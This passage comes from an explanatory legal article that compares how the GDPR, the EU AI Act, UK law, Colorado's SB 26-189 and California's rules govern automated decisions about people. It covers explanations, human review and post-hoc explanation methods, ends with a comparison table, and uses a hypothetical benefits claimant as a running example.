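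These articles would help Ms A in a case that Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover. If her caseworker really examines her file before he opens the investigation, the decision is not solely automated, but the office must still explain what part the score played. However, the caseworker holds the power to reverse the result. Article 86 gives Ms A a right to an explanation but not to have the decision reconsidered, so she would have to seek that under national administrative law.

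The Act does not require a readable model. Article 13 comes closest to requiring one, but a deployer might learn to interpret a score correctly from error rates, instructions and a SHAP chart without being able to follow the calculation. It is unclear whether courts will accept this, and whether the "main elements of the decision" include the reasons for the score. The office might answer that the main elements were Ms A's high score and a caseworker's view that it was credible. She could fairly reply that they were her late papers and her supposed move.

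Under Article 14, overseers must remain aware of automation bias, although the experiments described earlier suggest that awareness alone does little to reduce it. An article in the National Law Review argues that oversight must be substantive, so that the responsible person can critically assess the output.

Readable software can also fall outside the Act, which is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Act would therefore probably not cover a formula like the one in Robodebt. The GDPR, by contrast, covers automated processing of personal data by any kind of software.

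The main duties were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, people in Ms A's position rely mostly on the GDPR and national law.

### The United Kingdom, Colorado and California

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that UK organisations can now base automated decisions on a legitimate interest, such as preventing fraud, without a contract or consent. They must still tell people about the decisions and let them contest the result and get a human review. The law firm therefore does not think Uber's process would have been legal in the UK.

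UK law drops most of the prohibition but keeps the means of correcting decisions. It is less clear how much an organisation has to explain. UK courts do not have to follow CJEU rulings made after Brexit, so a British judge may accept a more general account than CK was entitled to. A counterfactual would probably be enough, and a list of the main factors might be too.

In the United States, Colorado replaced its earlier AI law before enforcing it. The new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people, according to The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). According to Mondaq's article, even genuine human review does not necessarily take such a system out of the law's scope.

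When a decision goes against someone in Colorado, the organisation has 30 days to describe the technology's role in plain language. The person can ask to see certain personal data, have errors corrected and get a meaningful human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The description of the technology's role does not have to give the reasons for the result. A company could probably comply by writing that software had ranked the application and an employee had relied on the ranking, without using any explanation method. The law excludes certain fraud-prevention systems.

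Colorado's attorney general cannot enforce the law yet. The federal Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the original version in April 2026, and the court issued an order, agreed between the parties, that also covers the replacement. The plaintiff has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final regulations to ask for a preliminary injunction. The order does not invalidate the law, but it bars the attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, for example, violations up to 15 March would be exempt from state enforcement, even though the law had applied since January.

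California's rules cover businesses, not courts or welfare offices. From 1 January 2027, they apply to technology already in use that wholly or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about jobs, housing, education, finance or health care. A business must give notice before using the technology and answer people's requests for information about it. People can also opt out, with several exceptions, including when the business offers an appeal to a qualified human reviewer.

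Of these laws, California's has the clearest test for that reviewer. The reviewer must understand and evaluate the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. In Ms A's office, a caseworker who could not look at her lease would fail the test, as would one whose manager forbade him to depart from the score. A reviewer who passed might still not know how a network had produced the score of 70. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether "understanding" an output requires that knowledge, and whether a post-hoc explanation can supply it.

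None of these laws expressly requires a readable model. They differ more in what else they require:

| Law | Explanation | Human review | Power to change the result | Is a post-hoc explanation enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (in force) | Procedure and principles actually applied | On request, if the decision rests on a contract or consent | The person can correct data and, in the same cases, contest the decision | A counterfactual may be; SHAP or LIME alone is doubtful |
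| AI Act (main high-risk duties from 2 December 2027) | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Oversight while the system is in use | The overseer can reject or reverse the output | Unsettled |
| UK Act of 2025 | Information about the decision | On request | The person can contest the decision | Probably |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027, state enforcement blocked for now) | The technology's role, in plain language | If commercially reasonable | Correction of data, and reconsideration if commercially reasonable | More than the notice requires |
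| California's rules (from 1 January 2027) | Notice in advance and information on request | An appeal can replace the right to opt out | The reviewer must have authority to change the decision | Untested |
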